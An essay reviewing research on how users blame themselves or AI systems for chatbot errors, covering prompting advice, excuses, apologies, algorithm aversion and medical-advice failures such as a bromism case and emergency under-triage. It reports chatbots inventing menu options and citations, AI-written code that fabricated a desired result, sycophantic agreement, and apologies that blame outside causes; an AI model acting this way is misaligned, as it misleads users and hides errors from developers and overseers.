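The first juror moved all the AI's share of the blame to the company. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion, and the third blamed the company less than before. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, the victim's share, the user's share or both rose noticeably. In 26 of 95, at least one of those two shares rose more than proportional scaling would explain.

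Something similar may happen in an ordinary chat. A user who thinks the AI can't be blamed because "it's only a machine" still has to explain the failure. They could blame the company, but they might blame themselves, since they are the only other party in the conversation. This is speculation, because the jurors were dividing legal fault for serious harms to other people.

### Whether people know that the AI erred

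Onlookers may blame an AI system, when PowerPoint novices blame themselves, because the onlookers know what happened. Carro and Lagnado deliberately spelled out each party's contribution to leave as little ambiguity as possible. The PowerPoint novice had to work out alone, with very little to go on, that the zigzag option didn't exist.

Self-serving bias can't explain the difference, because it would have the opposite effect. Users would blame the AI more than onlookers do, since people judging a stranger have no self-esteem to protect. The studies that left the cause open also fit the idea fairly well. The treasure hunters got a result but no reason for it, and showed no clear tendency to blame the app. Niels and Janneck's participants, who were explaining breakdowns they had just experienced, showed no clear preference for blaming themselves or the system.

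But knowing the cause doesn't fully explain how participants assigned blame. When the user ordered the hacking, participants also knew exactly what the AI had done but still put most of the blame on the user. The stories also differ from everyday failures in that hacking a bank account is a crime, and doing it unasked looks much more like a decision than inventing a menu option does.

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Banks interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. In one, the chatbot revealed that it had been using a user's entire chat history to improve itself and its profitability. Five participants thought the user should have known better than to be surprised. In a more general part of the interviews, 17 participants brought up problematic human uses of AI, and one dismissed such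 issues as "a people problem".

None of these studies compares how people explain the same failure when they have and haven't been told that the AI was wrong. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by having novices follow a faulty instruction from an AI, telling half of them it was faulty, and asking everyone who was to blame. If the informed half still mostly blamed their own prompts, knowing the cause would turn out to matter much less than I have suggested.

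Some users notice a problem and don't blame themselves for it, but don't clearly blame the system either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants considered manipulative chatbot behaviour, such as agreeing with everything a user says. One said, "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong." Another thought it might be just a technical issue, and a few held nobody responsible. When users don't clearly blame the system, it is hard to know what they would report or to whom.

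### When self-blame is a reasonable inference

A novice who blames themselves may be reasoning quite well. Suppose that a user follows an AI system's instruction and it doesn't work. Either the instruction was wrong or the user slipped up while following it, and either is enough to cause the failure. Say that 10% of instructions are wrong, that a novice slips up 40% of the time and an expert 2% of the time, and that slips are independent of wrong instructions. These numbers are invented. For the novice,

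P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46

P(AI wrong | failure) = 0.10 / 0.46 ≈ 0.22

For the expert,

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.118

P(AI wrong | failure) = 0.10 / 0.118 ≈ 0.85

In this numerical example of explaining away, both users encountered the same failure and reasoned in the same way, but the novice should mostly suspect themselves, while the expert should mostly suspect the AI.

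Now suppose that the system improves until only 1% of its instructions are wrong:

| Share of instructions that are wrong | P(AI wrong, given failure), novice | P(AI wrong, given failure), expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.34 |

When 10 out of 1,000 instructions are wrong instead of 100, the novice has almost no reason to suspect the AI, and even the expert should usually look for their own mistake first. So self-blame may become more common as systems get better, and with good reason, though there will also be fewer AI errors for users to miss.

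Blaming the more likely cause can be sensible for a user but bad for oversight. With the 10% error rate, a novice who follows 1,000 instructions meets about 460 failures, 100 of which involve a wrong instruction. A novice who always blames the more likely cause blames themselves all 460 times. They are right about 360 times, but the developer hears about none of the 100 errors. An expert meets about 118 failures, blames the AI for all of them, and is right in 100 cases.

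Trying again can help. Suppose the novice repeats the same instruction, with a fresh 40% chance of slipping up each time. After two failures the probability that the instruction is wrong rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40²) ≈ 0.41

and after three it is about 0.63. A persistent novice therefore ought to begin suspecting the AI. But this assumes that each slip is independent of the last, and a beginner's mistakes often aren't. Someone who is looking in the wrong menu will probably look there again.

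The kind of failure matters too. The calculation assumes that a wrong instruction and a slip look the same from the outside, but a missing menu option is more specific than "it didn't work". Say that a wrong instruction always sends the novice looking for something that isn't there, while only a quarter of slips lead to that impression. Then the first failure already gives

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53

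which is slightly better than even odds that the AI is wrong. A novice who doesn't know that chatbots invent menu options can't use this clue.

The inference is also only as good as the beliefs that go into it. The advice in the PowerPoint and Excel study was often wrong. If half of all instructions were wrong, the probability that the novice had been given a wrong instruction would be 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, after one failure, and they should suspect the AI first. (This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers' accuracy scores don't translate directly into a share of wrong instructions.) Yet the participant who had looked for the zigzag option asked, "Because it is AI, how can it be wrong?" Anyone who starts from that belief will blame themselves however carefully they reason, because they have already ruled out an AI error.

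Users may blame the system more when an agent does the task itself. If an agent builds the PowerPoint slide, the user has fewer chances to slip up. If the novice's slip rate falls from 40% to 5% and the AI is still wrong 10% of the time, the probability that the AI is at fault for a failure rises from 0.22 to 0.69. The experiments on Microsoft's helpers and on the bank hacking story also suggest that people blame a system more when it acts with more autonomy. Users still have to notice the failure, which may be harder when they didn't watch each step.

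### The advice to "prompt better"

Even with an agent, the user writes the request, and a common response to a bad result is that the user should have worded it better. OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, have published guidelines for writing prompts. The advice is partly right. In the study by Khurana and colleagues, two participants asked SoftAIBot about one part of the task at a time and got the answers they wanted. Most participants typed something closer to a web search.

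SoftAIBot suggested a better prompt after every message, but only five of the 16 participants used the suggestions. Seven were confident that they already knew how to write a prompt. This seems to conflict with the finding that participants frequently blamed their own wording. The confident participants may not have been the ones who blamed themselves, or people may feel confident about their prompts until they get stuck.

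*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) compares more and less skilled users of AI products and finds that the skilled ones run into more failures. They work with the AI more actively, which makes its failures more visible, and they are more likely to recover from them. Less skilled users are more passive and accepting. So a smooth conversation may mean the user missed the errors, and someone who keeps running into problems isn't necessarily bad at prompting.

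Long conversations are ambiguous in a similar way. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting people's own evaluations of chatbots, participants said that 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts had failed, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. People tend to write another prompt because the first answer wasn't good enough, so follow-up prompts probably don't cause most of these failures. But someone who believes that good prompting solves everything could look back on a long, failed conversation and blame their own prompts.

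"Prompt better" can explain away almost any failure, because some other wording would nearly always have worked and users can conclude that they should have found it. When a new wording does work, it seems to confirm that the first one was at fault. Suppose that a chatbot answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, however the user words it. If 100 users get a wrong answer and rephrase the question, about 70 will then get a right one. Many will decide that their first prompt was the problem, although resending it would have worked just as often. They could find this out by resending the original prompt a few times in new chats, but few people working to a deadline will do that.

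A bad prompt can excuse some failures but not others. If someone asks "how do I animate" and gets general advice about animation when they wanted a zigzag, the vague question is a fair explanation. The prompt that produced the invented menu option was also clumsy. It described a shape that moves down, comes back up and is "almost like a zigzag". A clearer prompt might have led to a better answer, but the system could still be at fault, because the clumsy wording didn't require ChatGPT to name an option that doesn't exist. A developer would want to know about that error.

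Users don't always blame themselves for a long struggle. One participant in the *MonitrLLM* pilot sent 16 follow-up prompts and noticed inaccurate citations and facts. They described the answers as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", and rated the conversation four out of five.

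## How users excuse and forgive a system they rely on

The *MonitrLLM* participant apparently blamed the chatbot for its errors but still thought its answers were good enough. A user like this can keep trusting the system, or at least using it, for several reasons.

### What excuses protect

Weiner (1979), in *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*, linked locus to how people feel about themselves, as well as linking stability to their expectations and controllability to how they judge others. So different excuses can protect different things:

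| What the user thinks | What it protects | In Weiner's terms |
|---|---|---|
| "It was a one-off" | The expectation that the next answer will be right | An unstable cause |
| "It's no good at citations" | Trust in the system on other tasks | A stable cause, but a narrow one (low globality) |
| "It misunderstood me" | Trust in what the system knows, and goodwill towards it | A cause partly in the user's wording, and one that nobody seems to control |
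| "It still saves me time" | The habit of using it | Not a cause at all |

Strictly speaking, the last is a justification for using the system, not an excuse, since someone can find a chatbot worth using without trusting it.

Whether the one-off excuse is reasonable depends on the user's earlier experience. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a chatbot gets 2% of a certain kind of question wrong, and a 10% chance that it gets 20% wrong. (These numbers are invented.) After 20 correct answers and then one error, the probability that the chatbot is the unreliable kind is

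(0.10 × 0.80²⁰ × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.80²⁰ × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.98²⁰ × 0.02) ≈ 0.02

and it makes sense to call the error a glitch. But a non-expert user rarely knows that 20 answers were correct. They only know that nothing looked wrong. If they notice just a quarter of the errors, they would see errors in 5% of an unreliable chatbot's answers and 0.5% of a reliable one's. The probability is then

(0.10 × 0.95²⁰ × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.95²⁰ × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.995²⁰ × 0.005) ≈ 0.31

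So a user who counts 20 unchecked answers as 20 correct ones will be much too quick to forgive the next error.

Deciding that a task is unsuitable for a chatbot is often sensible too, because chatbots are worse at some tasks than others. But users may judge which tasks are unsuitable only by the errors they notice. They can easily expose an invented reference by searching for it, while an invented claim in a summary may be harder to detect. Someone who stops asking for references but keeps asking for summaries may therefore avoid only the errors they would have caught.

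The "misunderstood" excuse comes close to self-blame. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who listed the ingredients in their kitchen and asked a chatbot for a recipe using only those. Three times in a row, it suggested ingredients the student didn't have. The student then learned to write more specific prompts and felt they eventually "got the hang of it". But the original request was clear enough, and the chatbot had failed to follow it.

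A misunderstanding also seems like nobody's fault, so it gives users little reason to get angry. Reisenzein (2014) reports that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants mostly supported Weiner's account of how controllability affects anger, pity and willingness to help. Those studies were about people in need of help, but fluent language may encourage users to make similar allowances for a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the impression of a mind behind humanlike text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing the text comes from a computer may not stop people reacting as if a person had written it.

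### Graduate students who kept using chatbots

Viana and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at one US university, for an hour each, between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT, for work such as writing, summarising and programming. Thirty-five students reported hallucinations, though the interview guide included a question about whether a tool had ever given them a false "fact", which makes the high count less striking. Nearly all of them kept using the tools, and this needs more explanation.

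The researchers describe continued use as a cycle of risk, mitigation and justification. A failure alerts the user to a risk. The user does something to reduce it, then finds a reason to tolerate whatever risk remains. A new failure starts the cycle again. Students went through this cycle over errors in the output, the effect on their skills, and what other people would think of them.

One PhD student routinely had ChatGPT write all their code in R, a programming language for statistics. They spent two hours prompting it for help with a difficult operation and got nowhere, then learned the operation in half an hour from documentation and videos. Shortly afterwards, they noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data they put in. The AI-written code contained a function that generated the result the student was hoping for, and they had accepted the code without noticing the function. The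 student now turns to documentation and programming forums first and ChatGPT last, but still justifies using it for tasks that don't need complete accuracy.

The interviews produced these counts, among others:

| What students described | Students (of 36) |
|---|---|
| **Risks** | |
| Hallucinations | 35 |
| Misinterpreted requests | 31 |
| **Mitigation** | |
| Rewording prompts in a back-and-forth | 32 |
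| Checking answers without a language model | 31 |
| Losing trust | 25 |
| Giving up on the chatbot for some tasks | 22 |
| **Justification** | |
| Limiting use to certain tasks | 33 |
| Efficiency | 29 |
| Institutional demands | 17 |
| Other people's use | 15 |
| Putting non-native English speakers on a par with native ones | 9 |

At least 28 of the 36 students (33 + 31 − 36) both checked answers elsewhere and justified their use by limiting it to certain tasks. So most of these students knew that chatbots were unreliable, took precautions and then decided to accept the remaining errors.

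The interviews don't show how often the students took those precautions. A student who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully describe checking, and students who volunteer for an interview about AI may want to seem careful. When Yazan and colleagues recorded people's browsing instead of asking about it, many participants didn't check at all. Graduate students are also trained to look up sources, so other users probably check less.

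Viana and colleagues argue that the students' continued use of chatbots was coerced compliance rather than a sign of satisfaction. This seems too strong. Some students clearly felt pressure, especially those writing in a second language, but more students mentioned efficiency (29) than institutional demands (17). The 22 who stopped using chatbots for some tasks evidently had some choice.

### Explanations for errors

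Some excuses come from the system's makers. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing its errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

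An explanation can reassure people by making an error seem limited. Someone who knows why a system fails may feel that they also know when it will fail, and stop worrying about the rest of its output. The extra trust is reasonable if the explanation lets them predict the errors, but often it doesn't. For example, "chatbots predict likely words" is true of every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

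The explanation doesn't always reassure users, though. The student with the recipe knew that the chatbot produced words "based on probabilities" and concluded that they couldn't trust it, but still thanked it for its help. Spotting soldiers on slides is also very different from chatting with a modern language model, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

### Humanlike design

A humanlike chatbot can make users less likely to look for an explanation for its minor errors. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, reasoned that because people expect other people to make mistakes, a minor error from a humanlike chatbot will seem normal. They predicted that users would therefore make less effort to work out its cause and would stay more satisfied. Two experiments generally supported this.

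Users who notice an error but consider it normal may never ask whether it was a one-off or whose fault it was.

Brendel and colleagues conclude that humanlike design matters most for the chatbots most likely to make errors, such as those running on language models. This is reasonable advice for a company that wants satisfied customers, but it would badly weaken oversight, because users would ask the fewest questions about the systems that make the most errors. However, the theory is about minor errors, so it doesn't show that a friendly persona would make users forgive a large financial loss.

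Of the 36 students interviewed, 28 described the chatbot as a tool at some point, 25 described it in human terms, and 20 switched between the two. One told the chatbot to stop making the same coding errors, then immediately added that they knew it wasn't human. Viana and colleagues think that treating a chatbot as a person makes its failures easier to forgive, but acknowledge that interviews are a poor way to measure this effect.

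### Apologies

Chatbots often apologise when a user points out an error. The philosophy paper *Beyond bullshit* argues that these apologies are empty, because a chatbot isn't the kind of agent that can take responsibility. The apologies could still affect how users feel.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online workers conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who suspected it would have suggested something else to a boy. In another it invented a citation, and in a third it got a reservation time wrong. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm to Alice, and an explanatory one described how the error happened.

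Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favoured empathetic ones in the case about gender bias and had no clear preference in the case about the invented citation. The experiment measured which apology people liked, not whether any of them would make users rely on the chatbot again. Alice also detected every error and the chatbot then corrected it, whereas in real conversations a chatbot may apologise and then invent another citation.

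Two other experiments looked at trust after an apology. In one with 261 people, described by researchers at TU Dortmund, humanlike responses to a failure (such as apologies) and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally well, but people who got explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the system. In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played an investment game in which an AI agent gave them bad advice and then apologised. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, humanlike agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, while machinelike agents regained more when they blamed outside causes.

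If that pattern holds for chatbots, the apology that best restores trust may not be the most truthful one. When a chatbot attributes an error to "unusual data", the user may accept the excuse and see no reason to report the error, even if the developer could have prevented it.

### Cognitive dissonance or a sensible trade

Viana and colleagues suggest that some justifications relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs or self-image. Leon Festinger set out the theory in a 1957 book. A careful researcher who relies on a tool that invents references could relieve the discomfort by using the tool less, deciding that the errors don't matter much, or finding another reason to keep using it. One student thought AI was making other people too reliant, but compared their own reliance to using Grammarly, a program that corrects writing.

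Users may forgive a tool's errors simply because it is worth using. In *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction*, Holtzman and Nimrod (2025) held focus groups with 27 people, mostly well-educated young adults, about errors in technologies such as laptops, phones and navigation apps. Participants forgave errors in four ways: they weighed drawbacks against benefits, shifted responsibility to humans (including themselves), communicated with or about the technology, or accepted its faults.

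The first of these can be a perfectly good calculation:

net benefit = time saved − time spent checking − (error rate × share of errors that checking misses × cost of a missed error)

If a chatbot saves 40 minutes, checking takes 10, the error rate is 10%, checking misses half the errors and each missed error costs an hour, then the net benefit is

40 − 10 − (0.10 × 0.5 × 60) = 27 minutes

and the user should keep using it. If checking takes 45 minutes, they should stop, even if it catches everything. One of the students reasoned much like this when they stopped using chatbots to find research papers. Sorting through the fake references would have taken at least as long as finding real ones.

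Both accounts predict that people will keep using a flawed tool and give reasons for doing so, which makes the accounts hard to tell apart in an interview. They differ more clearly in what they predict about beliefs. People who are reducing dissonance should start to think that errors are rarer or less serious once they have committed to the tool, whereas people making a sensible trade can admit that it is wrong a tenth of the time and have no need to change that estimate.

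Researchers could test this by letting half of a group choose an AI tool, randomly assigning the same tools to the other half, and showing everyone the same errors. Dissonance theory usually predicts a stronger effect after a free choice, so the choosers should give lower estimates of the error rate. A cost-benefit account predicts no such gap if the two groups started with similar beliefs. It also predicts that users will switch quickly if a better tool becomes available at no extra cost.

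It is hard to explain the interviews by both dissonance and coercion, because dissonance depends on people feeling they had a choice. A student whose department expects them to use a chatbot already has a good reason for using it, and should feel less need to invent others.

The evidence on how effort affects forgiveness is also mixed. Viana and colleagues propose that the work of checking and rewording makes users value the tool more, as people often value things they helped to make. This would fit dissonance theory, but it is a conjecture. Participants in the focus groups were less forgiving when they had put more money or effort into fixing an error. That evidence is also weak, since it comes from a few conversations about technology in general.

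### Algorithm aversion

Many users are unforgiving. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a human who forecast worse, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

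Two more recent experiments found a similar pattern with AI advice, according to OwnYourAI's summary of *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. Participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made an obvious error. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the advice:

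weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 60 kg, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by 0.45 for the AI adviser and by 0.34 for the human one. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore it. These figures need some caution because they come from a second-hand account by OwnYourAI, a consultancy.

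Participants' stated confidence did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human, even though they relied on it less. In the TU Dortmund experiment, too, people expressed similar trust but differed in how much they kept using the system. Asking users in a survey whether they still trust a chatbot could therefore miss both people who have stopped using it and people who use it despite their doubts.

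People don't seem to be averse to algorithms in every situation. Participants in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) judged answers to economic questions and did not systematically prefer answers from humans. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that aversion occurred particularly in people who had seen the algorithm err.

### When users forgive and when they punish

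The forecasting experiments made errors easy to see, which may explain much of the difference between their participants and ordinary chatbot users. Participants found out whether a forecast was right, but chatbot users often don't learn whether an answer was, so by the time they happen to catch an error, they have also seen many answers that seemed fine.

Users may lose more trust in a system when it fails at a task they could easily have done themselves. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*, participants looked for targets with an automated aid, and the aid's errors on easy trials hurt their trust. Anthis and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect with AI-drawn diagrams. Perhaps people judge an aid that misses an obvious target more harshly than a tool that draws a simple diagram badly. If errors on easy tasks do reduce trust more, non-expert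 users will tend to be more forgiving than experts, because fewer tasks look easy to them.

High expectations can make users more forgiving or less. A long record of good answers makes it easier to believe that an error was a one-off, as in the calculation with 20 correct answers. But people who expect a machine to be perfect may treat a single error as proof that it is broken. One focus-group participant refused to forgive a new computer because it was new, while others easily forgave devices they had expected to be bad. Many people have now heard that chatbots make things up, which might make them more forgiving of such errors.

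Most people lose patience with repeated errors. A University of Michigan experiment, reported in *Robot* (2023), found that people became less forgiving of a robot after several mistakes and that their trust was hard to win back. The study tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to repair trust. Participants in the focus groups likewise thought they could overlook an error that happened once a year but not one that happened every week.

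How forgiving users are also depends on their alternatives. Participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments could switch to a human forecaster immediately. Focus-group participants were more forgiving when they had no good substitute or when finding one was too much trouble. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease because they can't afford a lawyer may have no better option than to ask it again.

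Chatbot users may also be more tolerant of errors than people who must accept or reject a forecast as it stands, because they can reword a question or edit an answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, though the study was about forecasts, not chatbots.

Developers may learn no more from users who punish errors than from users who forgive them. One focus-group participant was angry with a music app and wanted to complain, but couldn't find anywhere to do it on the company's website, so they switched to another app.

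## Medical advice from chatbots

Bad medical advice can be harder for users to notice than a fault in a music app. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may get better anyway, or may fall ill months later and never connect the illness with the advice.

Many people now ask chatbots about their health. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults a day, or roughly 15% of the adult population. That seems high, because in a 2024 poll one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month (cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Use has probably grown since, but the 40 million may also include people in other countries. At one ear, nose and throat clinic, 32% of surveyed patients had asked a chatbot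 about the condition that brought them there (*Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*).

### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice was always to cut down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

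Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that affects the mind, nerves and skin. The man had noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and thirst, but these all have more common causes. He told the doctors about them only after he began to recover. He was right that something was poisoning him, but the paranoia it caused may have helped lead him to blame the wrong source.

The doctors had better evidence. He first told them that he took no medicines or supplements, but his blood tests gave an odd result for the anion gap, which is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate:

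141 − (126 + 36) = −21

The gap is normally positive, so a figure this low suggested that the chloride reading was false. The hospital's equipment can misread bromide as chloride. After talking to Poison Control and ruling out other explanations, the doctors thought bromism was the most likely cause. He had not yet told them about the bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, and the top of the reference range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

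Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors didn't have access to his conversation. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The man may have misapplied a correct answer about chemistry or received a bad answer about food.

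Others were more willing to say what he should have done. A doctor's column in The Mining Journal, *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025), concluded that people must put their questions in the right context and read the answers critically. OpenAI pointed a reporter to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on its output as their only source (Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). It also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*). The column's advice is sound but hard to follow, since someone who doesn't know that bromide is poisonous has little reason to think their question lacks context.

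Current chatbots seem to handle this question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put it to four of them in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth did complain that their health answers left things out. That is progress, but readers find omissions harder to spot than false statements, as the experiment with missing steps in AI reasoning found.

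### What patients leave out

Bean and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether chatbots help the public judge symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care up to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

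| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | significantly more often than people using the models | about as often as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. So most of the models' medical knowledge did not reach the users, who ended up worse informed than if they had used a search engine.

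The transcripts roughly show where correct answers were lost. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with people, one came up about 69% of the time, averaged across the three models, but fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost before the model suggested a relevant condition, and at least 34 afterwards. The second loss may be larger, because some participants probably named a correct condition that the chatbot had never mentioned.

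Participants had trouble choosing between the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Participants partly caused the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant seems to have withheld a detail to test the model's suggestions against it.

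Patients who blame themselves for bad advice are therefore partly right if they forgot to mention a symptom. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues that the public should learn how to use these tools, and that would probably help. But patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a headache because it doesn't know the patient has a stiff neck, the patient's omission and the chatbot's failure to ask both contributed. The earlier calculation about the novice and the expert treated the user's mistake and the system's as independent, but here a better system would have prevented the user's mistake.

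A large randomised study supports this. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. The researchers work for Google and relied on participants to report their diagnoses correctly, but because the versions were randomly assigned, differences between patients are unlikely to explain the result.

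Some errors had little to do with what the user wrote. Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A real patient given the wrong advice might later have searched their message for a mistake, without knowing that someone else had written much the same thing and got the right answer.

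Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. But stronger models alone might not close the gap, since most of it arose in the interaction between the model and the person. Ordinary tests would also have missed the problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Developers therefore need real users to find this kind of failure, but the users don't have to notice it themselves, because researchers can find it by comparing users' answers with doctors', as they did here.

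### Inaccurate answers that seem valid

Patients who give a chatbot all the facts still have to judge the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

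They then ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants judged ten answers each without knowing who wrote them:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
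| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers, but they also rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones. With the same correction for false alarms as in the reasoning experiment,

(0.13 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.08

so they really spotted only about 8% of the inaccurate answers. The doctors' answers may have done worst because of how they were written. Some were abrupt and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand.

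An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" because three of the four physicians said "maybe", so accepting one was not always a serious mistake. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients. Someone with a real lump in their neck might read more carefully or be more eager to believe good news.

In the third experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones. In other research, people also prefer doctors when they know the source. Patients at the ear, nose and throat clinic gave a median confidence rating of 5 to doctors' recommendations and 2 to chatbots'. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that people intend to follow chatbots less than physicians, but that this evidence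 is mostly about intentions rather than behavior. A general preference for doctors does not help people tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. In a test of ChatGPT-4.0 described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, expert and non-expert judges agreed on only 34% of the answers.

### Missed emergencies

The most dangerous bad advice is telling a patient to wait when they need help now. Researchers use the term "under-triage" for recommending less urgent care than a patient needs.

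In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service inside ChatGPT, at first for a small group of early users (*ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone straight to an emergency department.

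The 64 responses came from four cases covering just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so they don't support the headlines about a failure to flag half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. A further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta included no under-triage.

The test format also affects the measured error rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, which required a single letter from A to D. It was 50% when the models replied in free text to a message written as a patient might write it, and 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. Every free-text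 miss still recommended same-day care. Many free-text answers also made emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report, which is reasonable in a conversation but relies on the patient to check it properly.

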